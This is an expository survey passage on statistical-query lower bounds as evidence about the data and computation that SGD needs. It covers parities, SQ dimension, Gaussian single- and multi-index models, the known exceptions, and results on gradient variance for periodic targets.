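# Neural network training as a statistical-query learner: what the lower bounds say about the cost of SGD

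## Background: gradients as averages, and learning from averages alone

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for training neural networks, adjusts a network's numerical parameters in many small steps, each based on an average over a few training examples. A statistical-query (SQ) algorithm is an idealised learner that can access the data only through such averages, each with a small error. Michael Kearns introduced the idea in 1993 to study learning from mislabelled examples. Because this access is so limited, researchers can prove that certain tasks require a very large number of averages, or extremely accurate ones, without relying on unproven assumptions about which computations are hard. They use these results, called SQ lower bounds, as evidence about how much data and computation SGD needs. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely SGD resembles an SQ algorithm.

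### Supervised learning and SGD

In supervised learning, the data are pairs (x, y). The input x is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the label y is the quantity to predict. The pairs come independently from a fixed, unknown distribution, and the aim is to find a function that predicts y well on new pairs from the same distribution. A neural network is a function f(x) with P adjustable parameters, which we write as θ. In the simplest case, it has one layer of m neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the results.

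A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The squared loss on one example is ½(f(x) − y)², where the factor ½ only simplifies the algebra. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) distinguishes this sample loss from the population loss L(θ), its average over the whole distribution. The goal of learning is to make the population loss small. The learner can't compute it exactly because the distribution is unknown, but can estimate it by averaging the sample loss over n examples.

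The gradient ∇L(θ) is the list of P derivatives of the loss, one for each parameter. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of it and repeats. SGD replaces the population gradient, which is out of reach, with the gradient averaged over a minibatch of b examples:

θ ← θ − η · (average over the minibatch of the gradient of the sample loss)

Here η is the learning rate. If the examples are fresh, the minibatch gradient equals the population gradient plus an error that averages to zero. Online SGD uses each example once, so T steps use n = bT examples. Practical training often passes over the same examples several times.

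### The statistical-query model

A statistical query consists of a function φ(x, y) with values in [−1, 1] and a tolerance τ. The oracle STAT(τ), an imaginary device that stands between the learner and the data, returns some number v with

|v − E[φ(x, y)]| ≤ τ,

where E denotes the average over the data distribution. In the original definition, which Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, gives in its journal form, φ takes only the values 0 and 1, so that every query asks for a probability: for instance, how often an input with a positive third coordinate carries the label 1. Little has changed since. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) uses the same oracle with φ ranging over [0, 1], and moving between these ranges alters τ by a factor of two at most.

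The learner may choose each query based on earlier answers and may do any amount of computation between queries. A typical lower bound is stated only in terms of the number of queries and their tolerance.

Kearns's interest was in noise. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 and someone flips each of them independently with probability 0.2. The average of y·h(x), for any function h, then shrinks by the factor 1 − 2(0.2) = 0.6, and the learner can undo the damage by dividing by 0.6. The repair costs some extra examples, because the division also magnifies the sampling error. A method that depends on every single label being right has no such remedy. Kearns proved that any class of functions that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable from examples with flipped labels, at any flip rate below one half. (The converse question leads to the parities, which defeat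 the model and are the subject of the next section.)

The definition requires only that v lie within τ of the true average, so in effect an adversary picks the error. This strengthens positive results, because an algorithm that succeeds with STAT(τ) succeeds with any source of averages accurate to τ. Lower bounds are weaker for the same reason, since a proof that no algorithm succeeds may rely on an oracle that always returns the least informative value allowed.

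A fixed tolerance is also a crude description of sampling. An event with probability one in a thousand is much easier to pin down, in absolute terms, than a coin flip. Feldman and four colleagues therefore introduced a second oracle in *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012). As Feldman (2016), in *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity*, defines it, VSTAT(n) takes a function φ with values in [0, 1] and true average p, and returns a v with

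|v − p| ≤ max{1/n, √(p(1 − p)/n)}.

For a φ that takes only the values 0 and 1, the square root is the standard deviation of an average over n independent examples. With n = 10,000, the permitted error is 0.005 when p = ½ and about 0.001 when p = 0.01, and it never falls below 0.0001. *Dealing with Range Anxiety in Mean Estimation via Statistical Queries* (2016) compares the permitted error to the 95% confidence interval, up to a small constant, and adds that the match can fail for functions with intermediate values. VSTAT(n) is at least as strong as STAT(1/√n), so a lower bound against VSTAT(n) is the stronger result. VSTAT(n) is still an adversarial oracle, so its errors resemble sampling errors only in size.

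One restriction of the model matters more than any other for neural networks. A correlational statistical query (CSQ) has the form E[y h(x)]: the learner chooses h, a function of the input alone, and receives its approximate correlation with the label. Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, a survey, traces the restriction to work by Bshouty and Feldman in 2002, and repeats their observation that for labels ±1 it costs almost nothing. Any query splits as

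E[φ(x, y)] = ½ E[y(φ(x, 1) − φ(x, −1))] + ½ E[φ(x, 1) + φ(x, −1)],

and the second term does not involve the label at all. A learner that knows the input distribution can work it out unaided, and the first term is correlational.

The restriction to correlational queries matters when labels are real-valued. Let the inputs be independent standard Gaussians and let y be x₁ multiplied by a random sign. Then E[y h(x)] = 0 for every h, so correlational queries provide no information. But y²x₁² has average 3 and y²x₂² has average 1, so a learner can immediately identify the relevant coordinate with a general query (cut off at some large value to keep it bounded).

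### The squared-loss gradient as a set of queries

By the chain rule, the derivative of ½(f(x) − y)² with respect to one parameter is (f(x) − y) times the derivative of f(x). Averaging over the distribution and collecting all P parameters gives

∇L(θ) = E[(f(x) − y)∇f(x)] = E[f(x)∇f(x)] − E[y∇f(x)].

The term E[f(x)∇f(x)] contains no label and depends only on the current network, which the learner knows, and the distribution of the inputs. All of the gradient's information about the target is therefore in E[y∇f(x)]. Each entry is a correlational query in which h is the derivative of the network's output with respect to one parameter. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, single out the same term to explain why correlational queries capture gradient methods with squared loss.

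For a single neuron f(x) = a·max(0, w·x), the derivative with respect to the weight w_i is a·x_i when w·x is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient query therefore measures how strongly the label correlates with each input coordinate on the half of the space where the neuron is active.

One step of gradient descent on P parameters thus makes P queries, and T steps make TP. A network with a million parameters, trained for 100,000 steps, makes 10¹¹ queries. (If a derivative ranges over [−B, B] instead of [−1, 1], dividing it by B gives a valid query, and the error in the gradient is then B times the tolerance.) So if a task needs 2¹⁰⁰ queries, about 10³⁰, at a given tolerance, no network of practical size could learn it from gradients of that accuracy, whatever its architecture or initialisation. Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) make this argument in *On the Complexity of Learning Neural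 Networks*. They describe training as a loop that evaluates a function, fixed by the current weights, on a batch of examples and uses the result to update the weights. The query functions are derivatives of the loss.

The gradient has the correlational form for the squared loss, but not for every loss. For the absolute loss |f(x) − y|, the gradient is E[sign(f(x) − y)∇f(x)]. This is still an average over the data, so it is a statistical query, but the label is now inside a nonlinear function.

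### How many examples answer a query

Real training has examples and no oracle. The obvious substitute for an oracle is the average of φ over n examples, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds its error. It follows from a more general result, McDiarmid's inequality, which *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* states with its constants. Suppose that replacing one of n independent examples changes a statistic by at most c. Then the probability that the statistic exceeds its mean by λ or more is at most exp(−2λ²/(nc²)). For an average of values in [−1, 1] the change is at most c = 2/n, so the bound is exp(−nλ²/2). Errors in the other direction double it. Adding up the failure probabilities of q queries, all fixed before anyone looks at the sample, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ every answer is accurate to within

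τ = √(2 ln(2q/δ)/n).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, a single query is accurate to about 0.03, and a million simultaneous queries, enough for one full gradient of a million-parameter network, are all accurate to about 0.06. The number of queries affects the error only through a logarithm, while halving the error takes four times as many examples. With a minibatch of b = 100, the guarantee for a single query is only about 0.33, and SGD relies on many small steps to average out such errors.

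Solving for n gives n = 2 ln(2q/δ)/τ². This proves that about 1/τ² examples, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to simulate an SQ algorithm with tolerance τ, provided its queries do not depend on the sample. Kearns showed that one sample also works for an algorithm that chooses its queries as it goes, if the sample is large enough to give accurate answers to all the queries it might make at once.

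Lower bounds need the implication in the other direction. Suppose someone proves that a task is impossible with a reasonable number of queries unless τ is below 0.01. No general theorem then implies that SGD needs at least 10,000 examples. That conclusion relies on the τ ≈ 1/√n heuristic, which assumes that fewer examples would leave errors larger than 0.01. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, use it to turn a tolerance into a sample size, but warn that the argument is "only a heuristic" because sampling errors are random, not adversarial. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024) similarly treat the n in VSTAT(n) as a number of examples and call this the standard heuristic.

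One place the analogy may fail is the nature of the error. An SQ lower bound shows that some pattern of errors of size τ defeats the learner, but the errors in a minibatch gradient need not follow that pattern. Barzilai and Shamir describe them as zero-mean, dependent on the data, generally larger in some directions than in others, and changing as training proceeds. A learner might do better with such errors than with adversarial ones. Reyzin's survey includes an oracle closer to practice, the "honest" oracle, which draws a fresh sample for each query and returns the query's average over that sample.

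The other place is the reuse of examples. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function chosen without knowledge of the sample. From the second pass over the data onward, the network's parameters, and therefore the query functions, depend on the same examples that supply the next gradient. In an extreme case, the labels are random signs, and h(x) equals the recorded label at each training input and zero elsewhere. The average of y·h(x) over the training sample is then exactly 1, while for continuous inputs the true average is 0. Reuse can also help the learner. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, point out that a second gradient step on the same example contains the label inside a nonlinear function, even with the squared loss. The combined update then carries information that no correlational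 query contains.

Opinion has shifted on how seriously to take these gaps. Song and colleagues counted all known variants of SGD as SQ algorithms without reservation. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the lower bounds apply "most cleanly" to gradient descent on the population loss with added random noise, since ordinary minibatch SGD sees individual samples. Theorems settle whether the bounds apply for some versions of SGD, and according to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), the answer depends on the numerical precision of the gradients and the size of the minibatch.

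### Gaussian inputs and hidden directions

Most of the sharp results concern a simple family of tasks. The input x has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The label depends on x only through its component along one unknown unit vector u:

y = g(u·x), possibly with added noise.

This is a single-index model, and g is its link function. A multi-index model has r hidden directions, usually far fewer than d, and y = g(u₁·x, …, u_r·x). *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) calls the span of these directions the index space. Examples include a network with r neurons in its first layer and the product of the signs of r projections. These models test whether a network can discover the few features that matter. The Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction, so the inputs alone carry no information about u, and a learner must find it through the labels.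 Bruna and Hsu note that, in principle, a modest sample of roughly dr/ε² examples should determine the index space to accuracy ε, but the method that achieves this searches through a vast list of candidate subspaces and is generally intractable.

Hermite polynomials make these models easy to analyse. In normalised form the first few are

h_0(z) = 1, h_1(z) = z, h_2(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h_3(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

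For a standard Gaussian z, the average of h_j(z)h_k(z) is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Any link function with finite variance is a sum of them, g = α_0h_0 + α_1h_1 + α_2h_2 + …, much as a sound wave is a sum of pure tones. Their most useful property concerns two different directions. For unit vectors u and v,

E[h_k(u·x) h_k(v·x)] = (u·v)^k.

For k = 2, let m = u·v, s = u·x and t = v·x. Both s and t are standard Gaussians with correlation m, so t = ms + √(1 − m²)c, where c is a standard Gaussian independent of s. With s fixed, the average of t² over c is m²s² + 1 − m², because c has mean zero and the cross term vanishes. The average of t² − 1 is therefore m²(s² − 1), so h_2(t) averages to m²h_2(s). Multiplying by h_2(s) and averaging over s gives m², since the average of h_2(s)² is ½(E[s⁴] − 2E[s²] + 1) = ½(3 − 2 + 1) = 1. For general k, averaging over c turns h_k(t) into m^k h_k(s), and the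 rest of the argument is the same.

In high dimension, this identity makes different targets almost uncorrelated. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.01 when d = 10,000. The functions h_k(u·x) and h_k(v·x) then have a correlation of about 0.01 for k = 1, 10⁻⁴ for k = 2 and 10⁻⁸ for k = 4. Suppose the target is h_4(u·x) and a learner guesses a random direction v and queries the correlation of y with h_4(v·x). The true answer is of order 10⁻⁸, far below any realistic tolerance. This doesn't prove a lower bound, because better queries exist, but it shows where the difficulty comes from.

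Low degrees are easier. When α_1 is not zero, the true answers to the d correlational queries E[y x_i] are α_1u_i, which give the hidden direction coordinate by coordinate. A typical u_i has size 1/√d, so the tolerance must be smaller than that, and the heuristic predicts that the learner needs more than about d examples. The heuristic is right in this case, since Bruna and Hsu compute the estimator's error directly and also find that n must be much larger than d.

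For g(z) = z², the coefficient α_1 is zero, so the averages for all d of those queries are zero. The learner has to query pairs of coordinates instead. For i ≠ j, the average of y x_i x_j is 2u_iu_j, which is of order 1/d. Estimating each average separately would require a tolerance below 1/d and so, by the heuristic, more than about d² examples. But Bruna and Hsu report that order d examples suffice if the learner arranges the averages in a matrix and takes its leading eigenvector. Sampling errors in different entries partly cancel when the eigenvector is computed, whereas an adversary could choose errors that reinforce each other.

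## Parities and the counting argument, 1993 to 2017

### Noisy labels and the class that did not fit

When Kearns proposed statistical queries in 1993, researchers knew a few algorithms that tolerated flipped labels but had no general method for building more. Many standard methods relied on fitting the sample exactly. Suppose a learner must find an unknown rectangle from points labelled "inside" or "outside". With clean labels it can return the smallest rectangle that contains every "inside" point, but a single distant point with a flipped label stretches that rectangle far beyond the true one. Kearns's version cuts each axis into narrow intervals and estimates how often a point in each interval is labelled "inside". The left edge of the rectangle lies where this frequency first rises. Random flips change all the frequencies in a predictable way, so the learner can still find the edge.

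Kearns showed that almost every class of functions then known to be efficiently learnable could also be learned efficiently from statistical queries, which raised the question of whether statistical queries can do everything that examples can. Parities show that they can't. In the parity problem, x consists of d independent fair bits with values ±1, and the label is χ_S(x), the product of the bits in a hidden subset S. If S = {2, 5, 9}, the label is x₂x₅x₉. Flipping any one of these bits flips the label, so a learner that looks at only two of them finds no relation to the label.

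Parities are easy to learn from examples without noise. Replacing the values 1 and −1 with 0 and 1 turns a parity into a sum modulo 2 and each example into a linear equation in d unknowns, which record whether each bit belongs to S. Gaussian elimination solves this system by adding equations to one another until each unknown is isolated. For d = 100, it needs little more than 100 examples and about a million elementary operations.

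Statistical queries fail on the same problem. Kearns showed that the true answer to any query for a probability has variance at most 1/2^(d+2) over the 2^d possible hidden subsets. By Chebyshev's inequality, with d = 100 and a tolerance of 0.001, at most two parities in 10²⁵ have a true answer further than the tolerance from the mean over all parities. The oracle can therefore answer each query with that query's mean, and a polynomial number of queries rules out almost none of the parities.

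### How many parities one query can rule out

*When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) gives a shorter argument that uses a direct count instead of the variance and applies to any family of mutually uncorrelated functions.

Parities are such a family. In the product χ_S(x)χ_T(x), every bit in both subsets appears twice and drops out because its square is 1, leaving the product of the bits in exactly one subset. This product averages 0 if S and T differ, because at least one fair bit remains, and is always 1 if they are equal.

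Now let the learner ask for the correlation of the label with some function h, whose values lie in [−1, 1]. If the target is χ_S, the true answer is c_S = E[χ_S(x)h(x)]. The 2^d parities are perpendicular unit vectors that span the whole space of functions on d bits, so Parseval's identity, which is Pythagoras's theorem in 2^d dimensions, gives

Σ_S c_S² = E[h(x)²] ≤ 1.

The squares of h's correlations c_S with the parities sum to at most 1, so fewer than 1/τ² parities can have |c_S| above τ. At τ = 0.01, that is fewer than 10,000 parities, whatever h is chosen.

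The adversary answers 0 to every query. This answer is valid for every target except the few with |c_S| > τ, so q queries rule out fewer than q/τ² candidates. Adapting queries to earlier answers doesn't help the learner, since every answer is the same. Choosing a clever final hypothesis doesn't help either, because any hypothesis correlates above τ with at most 1/τ² parities. Hence, if F is the set of candidates and the learner makes fewer than |F|τ² − 1 queries, some candidate is consistent with all the answers and almost uncorrelated with the hypothesis. On that target, the hypothesis has a squared error of at least 1 − 2τ, while a constant prediction of 0 has an error of 1.

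The argument treats only correlational queries, but as the previous section showed, this is no restriction for ±1 labels and a known input distribution.

### From parities to any nearly uncorrelated family

*Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1994) measures how hard any class is to learn from statistical queries by how many nearly uncorrelated functions it contains. The SQ dimension of a class, for a given input distribution, is the largest N such that the class contains N functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/N³ in absolute value. If N is at least 16 and no query has a tolerance below N^(−1/3), the learner needs at least N^(1/3)/2 queries to do appreciably better than guessing.

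Conversely, N queries are always enough to do slightly better than guessing. A learner can take a largest set of nearly uncorrelated functions in the class and query the target's correlation with each, using a tolerance of 1/(3N³). At least one correlation must be large enough to detect, since otherwise the target could join the set and make it larger. The gap between N^(1/3) and N is wide but polynomial, so the bounds can still sort classes into feasible and infeasible.

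The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, an older measure of difficulty, governs how many random examples are needed to learn a class. For parities on d bits it is proportional to d, while the SQ dimension is 2^d. Random examples therefore carry a lot of information about a parity, but the SQ oracle's answers contain almost none of it.

Blum and colleagues used parities to show that learning small decision trees, a more practical class, takes a superpolynomial number of statistical queries, even under uniform inputs. A parity of log₂ d bits needs a decision tree with only d leaves. With d = 1,024 inputs, there are about 3 × 10²³ parities of ten bits, and each can be computed by a tree with 1,024 leaves. They concluded that no simple modification of ID3, a popular program for growing decision trees, would learn small trees in general.

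The version of the bound that papers on neural networks now use goes back to Szörényi, in *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning*, a 2009 paper that sought a really simple proof. It relaxed the permitted correlations from 1/N³ to 1/N and obtained a bound of (Nτ² − 1)/2 queries. In 2022 Damian and colleagues restated it with the correlation as a separate parameter. Let F be a finite family of functions with E[f(x)²] = 1 for each f, and |E[f(x)g(x)]| ≤ ε for each pair. Then a learner that makes correlational queries with tolerance τ needs at least

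|F|(τ² − ε)/2

of them to identify the target.

The proof again counts how many candidates a single query can rule out. Fix a query h with E[h²] ≤ 1, and let A be the set of functions in F whose correlation with h is at least τ. Adding up these correlations gives at least |A|τ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the correlation of h with the sum of the functions in A is at most the size of that sum, so

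|A|²τ² ≤ E[(Σ_{f∈A} f)²] ≤ |A| + ε|A|(|A| − 1).

The last step expands the square, where each of the |A| functions contributes 1 and each ordered pair contributes at most ε. Dividing by |A| and rearranging gives |A| ≤ 1/(τ² − ε) if τ² exceeds ε. The same bound holds for functions with correlation −τ or lower, so an answer of 0 rules out at most 2/(τ² − ε) functions. Dividing |F| by this number gives the result.

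For parities ε is 0, and the lemma gives |F|τ²/2, half the Parseval bound, because the lemma counts positive and negative correlations separately. When ε is positive, the bound vanishes once τ² falls to ε. This is because if every pair of functions has correlation exactly ε, the sum of a large family, rescaled to unit size, has a correlation of about √ε with every member, so a single query can detect something the whole family shares.

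The lemma also assumes that the learner must output a member of F. A wrong member has a squared error of at least 2 − 2ε, but a constant prediction of 0 has an error of only 1, so the lemma alone doesn't rule out a useful hypothesis outside F. For uncorrelated functions, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz extend the result to hypotheses outside F by counting the final hypothesis as one more query.

### Six hidden bits among a hundred

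Suppose the hidden subset contains 6 of 100 bits. There are 1,192,052,400 such subsets, but in principle very few examples are needed to identify the right one. Each wrong parity agrees with a random clean example half the time, so the chance that at least one wrong parity matches all of the first 40 examples is about 0.1%.

At τ = 0.01 the lemma requires 1,192,052,400 × 0.0001 / 2, or about 59,600 queries. The τ ≈ 1/√n heuristic turns this tolerance into 10,000 examples. Other sample sizes give other query counts:

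| Examples n | Tolerance 1/√n | Queries required, about |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5,960,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 59,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 600 |

In every row, n times q is about |F|/2, or 596 million. The bound is therefore a tradeoff between samples and queries, and a learner with a hundred times more data can manage with a hundred times fewer queries. Papers often present the bound as a minimum sample size, which is incorrect.

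The trade is close to the best possible for the oracle. Szörényi shows this by bundling candidates together, and the idea works at any tolerance. Split the 1.19 billion parities into about 119,000 groups of 10,000, and query the label's correlation with the sum of each group, divided by 100 so that its average square is 1. The true answer is 0.01 for the group that contains the target and 0 for all the others. A tolerance a little below 0.005 therefore suffices to find the group, and repeated halving then finds the target in about 14 further queries. (These query functions can exceed 1 in places, which Szörényi's definition allows.)

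A neural network with 100,000 parameters makes 100,000 queries in its first gradient step, more than the 59,600 that the lemma requires at τ = 0.01. After that step, the lemma no longer rules out success with 10,000 examples, but it gives no reason to expect it either. The bundled queries above succeed because someone designed them to cover all the candidates. The gradient's queries depend on the architecture and the current weights, and many of them may correlate with the same few parities, or with none of the six-bit ones.

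The bound is stronger when the subset is larger. There are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 bits out of 100, so τ = 0.01 requires 2.7 × 10¹⁶ queries, which would take the same network 270 billion steps. If it trains for 100,000 steps, it makes 10¹⁰ queries and would need about 27 billion examples according to the heuristic.

### Why researchers treat such bounds as evidence

SQ lower bounds are unconditional, unlike most evidence that a learning problem is hard. A typical hardness proof shows that a fast algorithm would also solve some other problem that researchers believe to be intractable. An SQ lower bound instead shows that the oracle's answers don't contain enough information to identify the target, even if the learner has unlimited computation between queries.

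The bound covers only algorithms that work through the oracle, so its value as evidence about computation in general depends on how many algorithms do. In *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques*, Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues (2012) list many that do, including expectation maximisation, simulated annealing, principal component analysis, k-means clustering and the usual gradient methods for convex optimisation. Some algorithms, such as the perceptron, an early rule for training a single neuron, didn't seem to fit at first, but researchers later found versions that do. Feldman and colleagues knew of only one algorithm that provably has no counterpart in the model, Gaussian elimination over a finite field.

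Feldman's second argument is that, for several central problems in learning theory, the SQ lower bound closely matches the running time of the best known algorithm of any kind. If the SQ model left out important techniques, algorithms would probably beat the bound more often. This argument is empirical, so its strength depends on the range of algorithms people have tried.

### The exceptions

Gaussian elimination beats the bound by combining individual examples. An average over the data treats each example separately, whereas elimination adds particular examples together until almost everything cancels. Noise destroys the method. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, compute that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability

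½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s.

Gaussian elimination on 100 bits typically adds up about 50 examples to isolate one unknown. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the value it finds for that unknown is correct with probability only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ above one half.

The same paper shows that learning from statistical queries and learning from noisy examples are not equivalent, using an algorithm that adds up fewer examples but collects many more. For example, with 100 bits divided into five blocks of 20, the learner draws about five million examples and groups them by their last block. Within each group it adds one example to all the others, which sets that block to zero. Three more rounds clear three more blocks, leaving examples that are each a sum of 16 originals. One of these may have a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, in which case its label indicates whether the first bit belongs to S.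 If 10% of the original labels are wrong, this indication is right with probability 0.514. The learner repeats the process some tens of thousands of times and takes a majority vote to decide whether the bit belongs to S, using roughly 10¹¹ examples in total. A brute-force search would have 10³⁰ parities to check.

With the best choice of blocks, the algorithm needs 2^O(d/log d) time and examples for a fixed noise rate. Both are nearly exponential in d, but they become polynomial if the learner knows that S lies within the first log d · log log d bits. No SQ algorithm can learn even this smaller class efficiently, because it contains a superpolynomial number of uncorrelated functions. The SQ lower bound therefore doesn't apply to every algorithm that learns from noisy examples, though for parities on all d bits this algorithm is only modestly faster than brute force.

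Blum, Kalai and Wasserman also considered queries about several examples at once, such as how often two random examples have the same label and an even number of 1s in common. Allowing up to about log d examples per query does not make the oracle much stronger, because any class learnable with such queries is also at least weakly learnable with ordinary ones. Elimination needs to combine many more examples than that.

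In a later exception with real-valued labels, the inputs are Gaussian and the label is cos(2πγ u·x), where u is a hidden direction and the frequency γ is high. Statistical queries are very inefficient here, as the next section explains, but in 2021 Min Jae Song, Ilias Zadik and Joan Bruna showed that lattice reduction recovers u from clean examples. Each label determines γu·x up to its sign and an unknown whole number. Any d + 1 input vectors in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, and applying that relation to the values γu·x gives an equation with known coefficients and small integer unknowns. The LLL algorithm, a standard tool from computational number theory, can find those integers, but only if the labels are exact to a great many digits, with at most exponentially small noise.

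Both exceptions exploit exact algebraic structure in noiseless labels. Feldman calls Gaussian elimination too brittle for realistic statistical problems, and the same is true of lattice reduction. No theorem rules out SGD carrying out such a calculation, and Barzilai and Shamir note that others have constructed a highly artificial network that learns parities by SGD.

### Average correlations and low-degree tests

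The SQ dimension applies to learning a function when the input distribution is fixed. Feldman and colleagues extended the counting argument to any problem about an unknown distribution. They compare each candidate distribution D₁ with a reference distribution D₀ by computing D₁(x)/D₀(x) − 1, a function that measures how much more likely x is under the candidate. To find the correlation of two candidates, they multiply the two functions, average the product under D₀, and take the absolute value. The statistical dimension at level γ (here a bound on correlations) is the largest N such that every subfamily containing at least 1/N of the candidates has an average correlation of at most γ, including each candidate's correlation with itself. Any SQ algorithm then needs at least N queries to VSTAT(1/(3γ)).

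Parities give a simple check. The reference distribution has random inputs and random labels. The function for the candidate S is then yχ_S(x), and two different candidates have correlation 0. In a subfamily of s parities, only the s self-correlations among the s² pairs are nonzero, so the average correlation is 1/s and N is |F|γ. Setting n = 1/(3γ) gives |F|/(3n) queries, or about 39,700 for the six-bit problem with n = 10,000. This is a third less than the lemma's figure, but it holds for the more accurate oracle.

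Averaging matters when a few pairs of candidates are strongly correlated. The planted clique problem starts with a random graph and connects every pair of vertices within a hidden set of size k. Two hidden sets that overlap heavily produce similar graphs, which spoils any bound based on the worst pair, but such pairs are rare. For a two-sided version of the problem with v vertices on each side, Feldman and colleagues proved that SQ algorithms need a superpolynomial number of queries when k is well below √v, if the oracle is about as accurate as v samples allow. The known efficient algorithms also stop working when k falls below about √v. Feldman later defined a dimension that also gives upper bounds, so it captures both the number of queries and the required tolerance.

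Another widely used form of evidence comes from low-degree polynomials. Researchers ask whether the values of some low-degree polynomial in the sample's entries differ between two hypotheses by clearly more than their random fluctuations. If no polynomial of degree around log d meets this condition, they often take this as a sign that no fast test exists. In 2021 Matthew Brennan and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, low-degree tests and SQ algorithms have nearly the same power.

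The theorem applies only to testing, where the learner must decide whether independent samples come from a reference distribution or from some member of a family. It also requires that high-degree functions of a single sample carry little information, which a small amount of noise in the data usually ensures. Without that requirement, the equivalence can fail. Suppose the reference is d independent fair bits, and the alternative is d fair bits whose product is always 1. One statistical query, for the average of the product, separates the two. But any d − 1 bits are independent and fair in both, so every polynomial of degree below d has the same average under both.

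Where the equivalence holds, an SQ bound and a low-degree bound for the same problem are nearly the same evidence, so having both should add little confidence. The SQ bound is more useful for neural networks because, as Barzilai and Shamir point out, low-degree methods generally don't apply to networks trained by SGD.

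## Small networks that gradient descent cannot learn, 2017 to 2022

A parity takes bits as input and changes value whenever a relevant bit flips. Practitioners mostly train neural networks on continuous inputs and smoother targets, so the hardness of parities is weak evidence about how hard their problems are. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers extended the counting argument to targets that are themselves small networks, with Gaussian or similarly well-behaved inputs.

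### Gradients that barely depend on the target

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, bounded how much a network's gradient depends on the target function. In their setup, the weights are fixed and the target h is drawn at random from a family H of mutually uncorrelated functions with E[h(x)²] ≤ 1. They proved that the variance of the population gradient over the random target is at most G²/|H|, where G² is the average squared length of ∇f(x), the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights.

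The proof combines two facts from earlier sections. With the squared loss, the target affects the gradient only through its correlations with the derivatives of f. By the Parseval argument, the squared correlations of any one derivative with all the h in H sum to at most that derivative's average square. Dividing by |H| gives the average over a random target, and summing over the parameters gives G²/|H|. The bound also holds for losses of the form r(y f(x)) with ±1 labels, such as the hinge and logistic losses, if the slope of r never exceeds 1.

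Parities on 30 bits give about 1.07 billion possible targets (|H|), so the gradient typically differs from its average over all targets by at most G/32,768. For 100 bits, the difference is typically at most about 10⁻¹⁵ G, close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. The network's architecture affects the bound only through G.

In the accompanying experiment, the target was the parity of a random subset of d bits. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, which output max(0, z) for a weighted sum z, and was trained with the hinge loss. Such a network can represent every parity, because three ReLU neurons can make a bump at one even count of 1s in the subset, and about 3d/2 neurons cover all the even counts. But accuracy after a fixed number of iterations fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing within any reasonable training time.

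A second experiment used tuples of k small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down, and labelled each tuple with the product of the k slopes' signs. A network trained only on this product learned more slowly as k grew, and for large enough k it made no progress in 20,000 iterations. Networks that also received a label for each image did much better after only 2,500 iterations. The matching theorem replaces the images with Gaussian vectors x₁, …, x_k and the slopes with the signs of u·x₁, …, u·x_k for one hidden direction u. The gradient's variance is then at most of order G²(k log d/d)^(k/2).

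A small variance does not by itself prove that training fails. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* calls its result strong evidence, but *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from the gradients on individual random inputs. The variance bound applies to the gradient averaged over all inputs, and averaging cancels this information.

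### Periodic targets

A parity is a periodic function of a sum, because its label alternates as the number of 1s among the selected bits increases. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) studied the continuous counterpart, y = ψ(w*·x), where ψ has period 1 and w* is a hidden vector of length 2r with a random direction. The inputs may follow a Gaussian, a mixture of Gaussians or many other smooth distributions. For Gaussian mixtures, the variance of the squared-loss gradient is exponentially small in the smaller of d and r², whatever network the learner trains.

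Shamir's illustration uses ψ(z) = cos(2πz), and gives the learner the right form of function, cos(2πw·x), so that it only has to find w. In two dimensions, with w* = (2, 2), the loss has three critical points: a maximum at zero and two global minima at w* and −w*. There are no bad local minima to get stuck in. For standard Gaussian inputs the mean squared error is very nearly

1 − exp(−2π²|w − w*|²) − exp(−2π²|w + w*|²)

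except close to w = 0. One unit away from w*, it is within about three billionths of 1, and its slope is about 10⁻⁷. In high dimension a random starting point almost certainly lands on this plateau.

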